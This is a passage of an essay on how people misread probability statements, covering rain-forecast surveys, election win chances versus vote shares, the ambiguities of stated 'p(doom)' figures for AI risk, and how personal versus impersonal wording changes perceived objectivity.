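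The two diagnoses rest on two views of what a rain forecast is. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler wrote in 1971 that a forecaster who gives a probability of 3/10 would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains, and that the forecast is about one unique situation. On this view the forecast is a credence, and it is complete once the event is clear. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that meteorologists measure a forecaster's accuracy over a whole class of days. Both can be right, since a credence about tomorrow is also one of the many forecasts that go into the forecaster's calibration. But on the first view, the weather report should also specify that "rain" means at least a hundredth of an inch at your house by midnight, while on the second it should add that rain follows 3 out of 10 forecasts like this one.

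Joslyn's third experiment fits the diagnosis of event ambiguity better. "A 70 percent chance of no rain" reduced the mistakes without naming a class of days. The wording makes clear that the forecast concerns whether it will rain, not how much of the day or the region will be wet. The missing class better explains the strangest answers, because someone who thinks of black clouds or meteorologists is looking for a set of things to take 30 percent of. Neither diagnosis has led to a way to prevent the misunderstanding, and Juanchich and Sirota note that earlier attempts to clarify the class helped only slightly at best.

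### The official definition is complicated too

The Glossary of Meteorology's *Probability of precipitation (POP)* defines the number as a forecast of at least 0.01 inches of rain, or the equivalent in snow, at a specific point over a specific period. The National Weather Service calculates it by multiplying two quantities:

PoP = C × A

The chance of rain is C × A, where C is the forecaster's confidence that it will rain somewhere in the area and A is the share of the area that will get rain if it does. In an example from Weather Guys' *What does a percent chance of rain mean?* (2024), a forecaster is certain of rain but expects it over only 60 percent of the area, so the chance is 1 × 0.6, or 60 percent.

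The formula multiplies C by A because a point picked at random in the area gets wet only if rain comes to the area, which has probability C, and then falls on that point, which has probability A. The product is the average chance of rain across all points in the area.

Very different days can therefore have the same forecast. As Discovery points out, a forecaster who is certain of rain over 40 percent of the area and one who is 50 percent sure of rain over 80 percent of it will both announce a 40 percent chance. The public cannot tell from the announcement which of these situations to expect.

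The formula also makes some of the "wrong" answers right in some cases. If a forecaster is certain of rain over 30 percent of the area, people who think "30 percent" refers to the share of the area that will get rain are right about that day. The answer most people in Eugene chose, a 30 percent chance of rain somewhere in the area, is right when the rain will fall either everywhere or nowhere (C = 0.3 and A = 1). If instead the forecaster is 50 percent sure of rain over 60 percent of the area, the forecast is still 30 percent (0.5 × 0.6), but the chance of rain somewhere is 50 percent.

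Experts disagree about the definition. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies that the Weather Service helped to fund, gives the generally accepted reading as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on a given percentage of days like today. But Murphy and colleagues marked "rain somewhere in the area" as a wrong answer, and the Glossary of Meteorology warns against confusing that with the probability of precipitation. Juanchich and Sirota describe a method in which forecasters run many computer simulations of tomorrow's weather, called an ensemble, and count those with rain anywhere in the area. *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?* (Schaefer and Livingston, 1988), a note for Weather Service forecasters, quotes a mathematician's remark from twenty years earlier that there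 were "quite a number of reasonable conjectures" about what the figure meant.

Official explanations have added to the misunderstanding. In 2002 the Dutch meteorological institute told readers of its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain. It then matched 10 to 30 percent with rain "almost nowhere" and 30 to 70 percent with rain "in some places", which suggests that the percentage describes how much of the region will get rain. Robert Mureau of the institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that it sometimes asked people, including meteorologists, what the forecasts meant, and that the confusion was striking.

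### How much of the confusion the questionnaires made

Respondents who pick the wrong option may have misunderstood either the forecast or the option. A US survey by Rebecca Morss and colleagues in 2008 suggests that the options may be the problem. It asked people twice what a 60 percent chance of rain means. The first time, 29 percent correctly chose rain on 60 percent of "days like tomorrow". The second time, with options like those used in Eugene, 19 percent correctly chose the one about a particular point. Only 7 percent were right both times, close to the 5.5 percent expected if the two answers were unrelated (0.29 × 0.19 ≈ 0.055). A correct answer to one question was therefore almost no help in predicting the same person's answer to the other. Most people apparently had no settled reading of the forecast, or chose whichever sentence sounded best.

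Juanchich and Sirota argue that sentences about "days like tomorrow" sound awkward. Psychologists call a statement fluent when it feels easy to take in, and people tend to treat fluent statements as more likely to be true. In a first study, 92 Americans rated five readings of a 30 percent forecast. The participants found the reading about days the hardest to understand and imagine, and also the least correct. Its most common clarity rating, chosen by 34 percent, was "absolutely incomprehensible". On this account, the correct answer in earlier studies was harder to understand than the three wrong answers offered with it.

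The second study replaced the obscure option with one based on the simulations that forecasters run: rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of 114 Americans, 59 percent chose it, 20 percent chose the region, 10 percent chose the time and 12 percent wrote their own answer. Among those who picked an offered reading, 67 percent were right, compared with 53 percent in an earlier survey by the same researchers that used the option about days.

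This is a serious challenge to the earlier results, but the 67 percent is probably too high. In a pilot study of their new wording, the researchers asked 121 people what each option was a percentage of. For the new option, 60 percent said simulations, but 29 percent said forecasters. Someone who believed that 30 percent of meteorologists expected rain could therefore have chosen "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" and been marked correct, particularly as the second study did not offer a separate option about meteorologists. The comparison with 53 percent is also between two surveys done at different times, not between randomly assigned groups.

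Another question in the second study is more informative because it avoids days and ensembles. Asked which prediction was "absolutely true", 73 percent of participants chose the statement that it was not certain to rain at all. Another 24.5 percent said rain was certain and only the place or time was in doubt. The participants were fairly young and well educated, and the forecast covered a whole state, which may have encouraged them to think about where the rain would fall.

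Results also depend on how researchers score people's own words. In the summer of 2013, Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues asked people in and around Reading, England, the question from the five-city survey (*Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?*, 2015). Only 27 percent chose the interpretation about days. But a third answered "other", and nearly all of them restated the forecast. Nineteen of these 91 people mentioned the chance of a dry day, so they knew that it might not rain. Among those who chose days, time or region, 47 percent chose days, the correct answer. In that group, 57 percent of people aged 40 or under chose days, compared with 38 percent of older people. People who preferred forecasts on a phone or website did about as well as those who preferred television, radio or newspapers.

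| Study | People | Answer scored as correct | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 79 in Eugene | Chance of rain at a particular point | 39% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 103 in New York | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | About two-thirds |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 647 in four European cities | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | A fifth to a third |
| Morss and colleagues, first question | US public | Rain on 60% of days like tomorrow | 29% |
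| Joslyn and colleagues, first experiment | US students | Can't tell how long or over what area | 43% |
| Abraham and colleagues | 271 in and around Reading | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | 27% |
| Juanchich and Sirota, ensemble question | 114 Americans online | Rain in 30% of the ensemble of forecasts | 59% |
| Juanchich and Sirota, certainty question | The same 114 | Not certain that it will rain at all | 73% |

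The shares vary so much partly because the researchers did not all test the same thing. Nearly everyone in Eugene, for example, chose an answer that left a dry day possible. Most of them failed only because the test also required them to distinguish a point from an area. The five-city survey did not test that distinction, so it would have given no reason to consider them confused.

Better questions reduce the belief that rain is certain but don't eliminate it. In an earlier survey of 1,337 Americans by Juanchich and Sirota, about half chose the reading about time or region. With the plainest question anyone has asked, about a quarter thought rain was certain. The questionnaires may have produced about half of the apparent confusion, and the rest is a real misreading of a very familiar forecast. This is a rough estimate because the samples differ.

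Ripberger and colleagues report that in nearly all the studies they reviewed that compared forecasts with and without a probability, people made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better when it included one. A person who can't define the percentage in a forecast can still use it sensibly by comparing it with yesterday's.

### Chances of winning and shares of the vote

A presidential election is closer to a one-off event than a day's weather. The same candidates seldom meet twice, and even an old voter has seen only a dozen or two elections. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, point out that most people know what to do about a 35 percent chance of rain, but that elections are too rare, and forecasts of this kind too new, for a 35 percent chance of victory to mean much to them. People are also far more familiar with another election percentage,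 the share of the vote.

A forecaster can turn an expected vote share into a chance of winning if she knows how far off the estimate is likely to be. For two candidates the formula is:

P(win) = 1 − Φ((50 − m) / s)

Here m is the expected share in percent, s is the standard deviation (the typical size of the error), and Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) uses the example of a candidate expected to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. She is one standard deviation above a tie, so her chance of falling below 50 percent is Φ(−1), or about 0.16, and her chance of winning is about 84 percent. Newspapers used to report the same poll as 52 percent with a margin of error of 4 points and call it a statistical dead heat.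 Gelman thinks this is more than a problem of perception, since even someone who understands probability perfectly has to reconcile the two descriptions.

Westwood and colleagues tested how 4,151 members of a national survey panel interpreted election projections. Everyone read about an imaginary race for the US Senate in which candidate A shared most of their views and was better qualified than candidate B. They then saw a projection, supposedly from a group of statisticians, that gave candidate A's expected share of the vote, her chance of winning, or both. The shares ran from 45 to 55 percent, and the matching chances from 13 to 87 percent. People then estimated both figures themselves. The average estimates for candidate A's strongest projection were as follows.

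| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Both rows are based on the same polls, but people who saw the chance of winning expected a vote share 8 points higher. That share would be an enormous victory by American standards. Gelman compares even 60 percent of the vote to Ronald Reagan's 1984 landslide.

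Some people mistook one number for the other. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it, compared with 0.6 percent who gave a share that close to the matching chance of winning when they had seen only a vote share. Over the whole experiment, 38 percent gave the same figure for the vote share and the chance of winning, but this includes the 17 percent of all respondents who answered 50 to both and may only have thought the race was close.

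Mistaking the chance of winning for the vote share cannot explain the whole gap. If 8.6 percent of the people who saw "87 percent" gave 87 as the vote share, the average among the others would still be about 62.5 percent, since (64.6 − 0.086 × 87) / 0.914 ≈ 62.5. The others seem to have inferred that anyone so likely to win must be far ahead. That inference would be sound if the forecast had a standard deviation of about 11 points, but the figures in the experiment imply one of about 4.4, which people who saw only the chance of winning could not have known.

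The two forms of the forecast were not perfectly matched, either. Half of the people who saw only a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken at face value, a margin that small would make a candidate with 55 percent of the vote almost certain to win, not 87 percent likely. This probably made little difference, because people gave similar answers whether or not they saw the margin.

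Showing people the vote share alongside the chance of winning helped reduce confusion between the two. Only 2.1 percent of those who saw both gave a vote share within one point of the chance of winning. Seeing the second number helps people rule out a misreading of the first, as stating the chance of no rain does in a weather forecast.

### Overconfident or underconfident?

The experiment annoyed Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. He said it showed that people are underconfident when they see a probability, which contradicts the researchers' argument, and that the journal should not have published it. Gelman replied that he could see no evidence of underconfidence in the paper. In the table above, however, people who saw an 87 percent chance of winning put the chance at 69.9 percent on average, so on that measure they were underconfident by 17 points.

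The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested how both sides could be right. People may read a 75 percent chance of winning as 65 percent and still imagine a landslide, because they are bad at converting between chances of winning and vote shares. The results fit this well, since people underestimated the chance of winning and overestimated the lead, and those who saw only the vote share underestimated the chance even more.

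Urminsky, Shen and Nero found the same pattern independently. *High Chances and Close Margins* (2018) reports five studies in which people judged a forecast to be more decisive when it was given as a chance of winning than as an equivalent margin of victory. A longer version by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, which Gelman discusses, has six main studies with 2,995 participants and a further 12 with 3,459. In one study, people who saw a real forecast of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 thought that it gave her 60.5 percent of the vote, when it actually gave her 52.6 percent. A commenter on Gelman's post objected that a margin does not determine a chance unless the likely error is also known. Urminsky agreed, but replied that the last two studies used strictly equivalent forecasts.

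The effect also appears in sports. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes a 2017 basketball game whose forecast could be presented as an 84 percent chance that the Golden State Warriors would win or as an expected winning margin of 10 points. People who saw the chance overestimated the margin, and people who saw the margin underestimated the chance. Across the basketball forecasts, people also bet more money when they saw chances, regardless of how familiar they were with the sport.

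It is less clear whether the misreading changes how people vote. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play an election game for money. Voting cost a dollar, and each player won or lost two dollars depending on whether their team won. Players voted less often when one team had a high chance of winning. Moving that chance 20 percentage points away from 50 percent lowered voting by 3.4 percent, while changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect. Confusion about the numbers doesn't seem to have been the cause, because the result held after the researchers removed players who misremembered them. Urminsky and Shen combined four studies with 854 participants and found no significant effect on people's intention to vote in real elections. Westwood and colleagues had also found no clear effect on intentions in their first experiment, but about 93 percent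 of their respondents said they would vote, which left little room for an effect. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether such forecasts could swing an election.

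## What a stated p(doom) leaves the listener to fill in

An election forecast names the election, but "a 10 percent chance of doom" does not specify what has to happen, by what date, from which cause or on what assumptions. This is event ambiguity, and even a listener who fully understands percentages has to resolve it.

### What has to happen, and by when

Scribner writes that "doom" is "in the eye of the beholder". Some people mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

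A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King's post of January 2024, imagines a misunderstanding between two people who expect much the same future. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely disempower humanity, and neither worries much that it will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives 90 percent. Bob counts only extinction, gives 5 percent and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in control.

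*Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom). One fears that AI will strip humans for their atoms, and the other fears a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everybody may live very well. Preventing these outcomes would plausibly take different work. Some people who think AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity still put p(doom) near zero, because they count only extinction as doom and expect AI to keep a few thousand people alive.

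Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent has taken on different meanings as others have repeated it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving it as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes Amodei's figure as the probability of "something bad happening". These are different events, since a civilization-scale catastrophe could stop short of extinction and many bad outcomes would be less severe than either.

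A p(doom) depends on the time period as well as the event. King lists, among the meanings of p(doom), AI killing us within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200 years, and he adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for AI killing us at any time. A later deadline can only raise the probability. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, a researcher formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time horizon. A listener can't tell from this figure whether Irving is more worried about the next ten years than Hubinger is.

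Stating a deadline helps only if it survives repetition. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" correctly, and a few lines later describes it as the greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The decade after September 2026 ends in September 2036. Possibly "the next decade" turned into "the end of the decade", which was the deadline in Jacob Coxon's post. The difference is large. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean a chance of only about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030:

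1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, so he presumably puts more of the danger in the later years, which would make the figure for 2030 lower still. Shendruk also says that he "put a one in ten chance" on the event, which presents his minimum as an estimate. She was writing an article about this number and had the original sentence in front of her, so readers who see the number in passing will surely misread it more often.

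### From which cause, and on what assumptions

King's post lists only dangers from AI, and a commenter asked whether a p(doom) should also include nuclear war and pandemics. King agreed that this was another source of miscommunication, because one person could report a high figure out of fear of bioterrorism and another could take it for fear of AI. Toby Ord's estimate shows how much this can change a number. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, he put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at one in six, or about 17 percent, and about 10 percentage points of that came from AI, so either figure could be taken for "Ord's p(doom)".

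The gap can be wider for lesser disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI of various sizes. They put the chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5 percent.

Other figures depend on a condition. Two items on King's list are the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the chance with no condition attached is

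P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI)

If someone thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, and a 20 percent chance of causing doom by that date if it does arrive, her overall p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. She can truthfully answer "10", or "20" if she takes the question to assume that AGI arrives. A listener who disagrees with her also needs to know which of the two probabilities to dispute. King points out that whether today's kind of AI can become AGI is a different question from whether people could control it.

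Estimates are also often conditional on what governments do. In Klainerman's account, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. As an illustration, if he thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall figure would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40 percent. A list that ranks Williams at 70, Irving at 50 and Hubinger at 10 would be comparing answers to three different questions.

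*Taboo P(doom)* identifies another ambiguity, in the word "doom". People usually mean the probability that a bad outcome will happen, but "the probability that we're doomed" could also mean the probability that the outcome is already inevitable. A person who expects disaster but thinks a treaty could prevent it would give a high number for the first meaning and a low one for the second.

### Whether the vagueness matters

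King would drop the term "p(doom)." He recommends describing the exact event to people who understand probability and using ordinary language, such as "It's risky," with everyone else. Defenders of the term answer that ordinary language is no clearer, since "I'm worried about AI" doesn't specify an event or a date either. They add that anyone who wants to know what a speaker means by p(doom) can ask.

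*In partial defence of p(doom)* treats the number as a quick way to find out what to discuss. If someone at an AI company gives less than 1 percent, its author suspects they don't know the arguments and explains them. If the person says 80 percent, they can go straight to discussing what people in that position should do. Once the conversation turns to reasons, the number is no longer needed. The author concedes that people who know the term may mean different things by it.

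This defence is persuasive for a conversation, where a gap as wide as that between 1 and 80 percent usually remains despite some disagreement about definitions (though not always, as Alice and Bob show). It is less persuasive for a headline, because the reader can't ask what the speaker meant. In print, a word like "worried" also has an advantage over a number, because it is obviously vague. "10 percent" sounds like the answer to a definite question, so readers may not notice that they have supplied the question themselves.

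### The same question to experts, in different words

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has more or less accidentally tested whether careful definitions solve the problem for specialists. Its older surveys asked people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to give the probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That wording left a lot open to interpretation, so in 2022 the group added questions about extinction itself.

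AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked some researchers, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." For others, it replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 5 percent for the first, broader wording and 10 percent for the second, narrower one. In 2023 the group repeated both questions and tried a third, which added "within the next 100 years" to the broader wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results.

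| Wording | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI shouldn't be higher than the median for extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that the difference in respondents might fully explain it, since the typical answer was near the divide between 5 and 10 percent.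 People like round numbers, so a few different answers could move the median from one to the other.

That was a reasonable view of about 150 answers to each question. It is less convincing for 2023, when AI Impacts got the same medians from far larger groups. The means allow a rough check. The standard deviations were 23 points for the broad question and 26 for the narrow one, so the standard error of the difference is

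√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points

The two means, 16.2 and 19.4, differ by 3.2 points. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap of that size less than once in a hundred surveys. But the effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because the higher mean is only a fifth more than the lower one.

AI Impacts mentions the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it matches a familiar picture, as a possible reason why naming a mechanism would raise the estimate. Most people picture an AI that escapes human control, while "future AI advances" calls up nothing in particular. *Against a General Factor of Doom*, a 2022 AI Impacts post, warns that people may answer every gloomy question with their general p(doom) instead of considering each one separately. That could explain why adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5 percent,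 but not why the narrower question got the higher answer. The median may also have stayed the same because respondents thought that a catastrophe would come within a century if it came at all.

Lay people may be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

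The survey also shows how quickly definitions are dropped when people discuss results. Grace's post used "x-risk" for one question and "human extinction" for the other, although both covered the same outcomes. One commenter at first found the higher figure for x-risk unsurprising, because x-risk is the broader category, then checked the questions' wording and complained about the labels. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that news headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which left out disempowerment. Gizmodo gave the figure as a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the question about losing control had a median of 10 percent.

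In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* repeated the broad wording word for word and compared the models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Some of that spread must be real disagreement about AI, but some may come from different ideas of what counts as "similarly permanent and severe", and the survey can't separate the two.

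### Which misreadings of rain could carry over

Even when the event is perfectly defined, listeners still have to decide what the 10 percent is a percentage of, a question that also confused people about rain forecasts. Respondents in the rain studies took it to be a percentage of the hours in the day, of the region or of meteorologists. We can only infer whether people do anything similar with p(doom). Extinction, unlike rain, is all or nothing, and that should rule out some of these readings.

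A 10 percent chance of extinction can't mean a share of the time, because extinction is permanent, or a share of the region, because a species that survives in nine countries out of ten is not extinct. The distinction between a point and an area, which most people in Eugene got wrong, doesn't matter here because extinction reaches everyone. A reader can correctly conclude from a 10 percent chance of extinction that she has at least a 10 percent chance of dying that way.

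A listener could take "a 10 percent chance of doom" to mean that 10 percent of people will die, which is the regional reading applied to people instead of land. "AI could kill all humans" rules this reading out. Forecasters have made it easier to believe, because the Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses the loss of 10 percent of the world's population as one of its events. "10 percent" can therefore be the size of a disaster as well as its probability.

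Calculations of expected deaths may encourage the same mistake. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent chance of extinction in a world of N people means an expected 0.1 × N + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1N deaths, or more than 800 million. But this figure is an average of two outcomes, one in which AI kills everybody and one in which it kills nobody, so it is not the death toll in either. Someone who mistakes the average for a prediction will think that disaster is certain and that most people will survive it. This misreading is plausible wherever "doom" is used without explanation.

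**Ten percent of experts expect it.** People can interpret a 10 percent p(doom) this way because experts can be counted whatever they are forecasting. Of the three misreadings, this one is probably the most likely to carry over from rain forecasts. A few people in New York and Berlin read a rain forecast as a vote among meteorologists, even though weather reports never mention such votes. Reports about AI regularly mention surveys of experts, often giving a share of experts and a probability in the same sentence. In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A reader who remembers "10 percent" and "researchers" could easily combine them.

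The average probability that experts give to doom matches the share of experts who expect it only in a special case. For example, if a tenth of experts were certain of doom and the rest were certain of safety, both would be 10 percent. Real opinions are spread out, and a researcher who puts doom at 10 percent does not expect it to happen. Hubinger's "I personally think" should prevent people from misreading his figure as a share of experts, as long as whoever repeats it keeps those words.

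**Ten percent each year.** People often meet risks as yearly rates, and a p(doom) without a deadline invites them to supply a year. Extinction is no obstacle here either, but because it can happen only once, the yearly risks don't simply add up. To reach the end of a decade, humanity would have to survive ten years in a row, each with a 90 percent chance:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

A risk of 10 percent a year means about a 65 percent chance of extinction within ten years, while 10 percent over ten years is only about 1 percent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). A listener who mistakes a ten-year risk of 10 percent for an annual one therefore makes the decade's risk six and a half times too high. The phrase "within the next decade" should prevent this mistake among people who read the whole sentence. The mistake is a real possibility when p(doom) is stated without a period, and Shendruk's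 "by 2030" suggests that time limits are easy to lose.

P(doom) can also be misread in a way that has no close counterpart in the rain studies. Shendruk describes the values as running from "no risk at all (0) to we're done for (100)". A reader could take this as a scale of how bad things have become, on which 10 would be reassuringly low, even though a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is a serious risk.

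### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked lay people what a stated p(doom) means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest. It surveyed people who attended a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey used the broad AI Impacts wording and told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band.

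The attendees had chosen to hear about extinction, and Kestin and Soares asked them for their own estimates, not to interpret anyone else's. They also labelled the bands with phrases such as "unlikely" and "roughly a coin flip", which made it clear that the percentages were chances. These labels are sensible in a survey of opinion, but they hide the confusion that researchers would look for in a study of interpretation.

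A suitable questionnaire would be cheap. Researchers would show a random sample of adults one of two forecasts, either "There is a 10 percent chance of AI doom" or "There is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036". Further versions could test whether people take a belief for a measurement. Everyone would first explain in their own words what the 10 percent is a percentage of, since the rain surveys showed that ready-made answers can create confusion of their own. Then they would answer questions about what follows from the forecast:

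- If the forecast is right, is it certain that AI will kill some people?
- If the event happens, what share of the world's people will still be alive?
- Out of 100 AI experts, how many expect it to happen?
- What is the chance that it happens within one year, and within ten?
- Would extinction through a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI count?

Each question would include the option "can't tell from this forecast", which is often correct for the vaguer version. Combinations of answers would identify the misreadings. Someone who says that deaths are certain and that 90 percent of people will survive has taken the figure as a share of the population. Someone who gives 10 percent for one year and a much higher figure for ten has taken it as a yearly rate. The same people would answer matching questions about a 10 percent chance of rain, to show how much of the confusion is specific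 to forecasts of doom. If a tenth of the public held a misreading, researchers could measure that share to within about 2 percentage points with 1,000 people for each version. Comparing the versions would show how much of the confusion a full definition removes.

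## When a personal credence is heard as a measurement

A listener who knows exactly which event a forecast is about, and by what date, still has to decide whether the percentage is somebody's belief or something somebody has found out about the world. In the 1982 essay *Variants of Uncertainty*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people experience uncertainty in their own minds differently from uncertainty in the world. A contestant who is unsure whether she got a trivia question right places the uncertainty in her own mind, while a football fan who is unsure whether the home team will win places it in the two teams and how they match up.

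Kahneman and Tversky also suggested a test. Uncertainty is in the mind if a person would naturally say "my probability is", and in the world if "the probability is" sounds better. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, note that this was a passing remark that relied on readers' intuitions rather than data. By this test, the uncertainty is in Evan Hubinger's mind when he says "I personally think it is >10%", and in the world when someone says "there is a 10 percent chance", though a speaker could use either to express the same credence on the same evidence. Psychologists have since tested whether listeners hear a difference, but their experiments concerned rain, football and medical treatments, so applying the results to p(doom) is an inference.

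### Knowledge and chance are a separate distinction

People can place uncertainty in the world and still treat it as missing knowledge rather than chance. The football fan places her uncertainty in the world whether she weighs injuries and form for this particular match or asks how often the home team has beaten this opponent in the past. But Craig Fox, Gülden Ülkümen and Bertram Malle, who distinguish missing knowledge from chance, would usually count her thoughts about injuries and form as a matter of knowledge, because a better-informed fan might have seen the result coming. She treats the result as chance only when she thinks of it as one of many similar matches.

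Uncertainty about AI often concerns facts about the world but doesn't involve chance. For example, a researcher may be 10 percent sure that alignment is hard. Because the fact she is missing is about the world, it sounds natural for her to say "the probability that alignment is hard is 10 percent". A speaker who uses such impersonal wording is therefore not necessarily claiming to have measured anything.

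People respond to these differences even when the numbers are equal. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, describe earlier studies in which people imagined betting on a die. The participants preferred a die that somebody was about to roll to one that had already landed out of sight, although the chance of a six is one in six either way. With real dice, the preference reversed.

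### Eight sentences about rain

Fox and Ülkümen paid 192 people online to rate eight ways of expressing an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Four were in the first person and four were impersonal. In each group, two used words of confidence ("certain" or "sure") and two used words of likelihood ("probability" or "chance").

Everyone rated every sentence on two scales. The first ran from 1 (the speaker's own subjective opinion) to 4 ("objective facts, computation, and/or consensus"). The second was about the speaker's reasoning and ran from 1 (most of today's signs point to rain) to 4 (it usually rains the day after signs like these). The average ratings were as follows.

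| Sentence | Opinion (1) or fact (4) | Today's signs (1) or similar days (4) |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 | 2.28 |
| I am 80% sure | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| It is 80% sure | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 | 2.38 |
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 | 2.47 |
| There is an 80% chance | 3.01 | 2.40 |

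Impersonal wording made the forecasts sound much more factual, by an average of 0.99 points on a scale spanning three points. The increase was larger for "probability" and "chance" (about 1.16 points) than for "certain" and "sure" (about 0.82). People usually state p(doom) as a chance or a probability, the terms with the larger increase.

The wording mattered far less to what people thought about the speaker's reasoning. Switching between the first person and the impersonal had no detectable effect on those ratings. Words of likelihood raised them by 0.13 points, barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.037), and no sentence reached the midpoint of 2.5. Readers of "There is an 80% probability" thought the number was more objective but were no more inclined to think it came from a class of similar days. If p(doom) works the same way, people could take an impersonal "10 percent" for a finding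 without knowing what it is a finding about.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect that a single headline would have. Participants saw all eight sentences, which encouraged them to look for contrasts, and they weren't told who was speaking. The sentences were also about rain, and "there is an 80% probability" of rain often does report a computation. The top of the scale combines facts and computation with consensus, even though a consensus about extinction from AI would still be a collection of opinions. We therefore can't tell from a rating of 3.12 which of these people had in mind.

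### Discounting a personal number

A 2016 paper by the psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen prompted Fox and Ülkümen's experiment. In five studies, Løhre and Teigen compared sentences like "I am 60% certain" with "It is 60% certain" and "There is a 60% probability". They concluded that listeners found the impersonal versions more objective and reliable, but less informative about what the speaker thought. First-person versions made the speaker more accountable.

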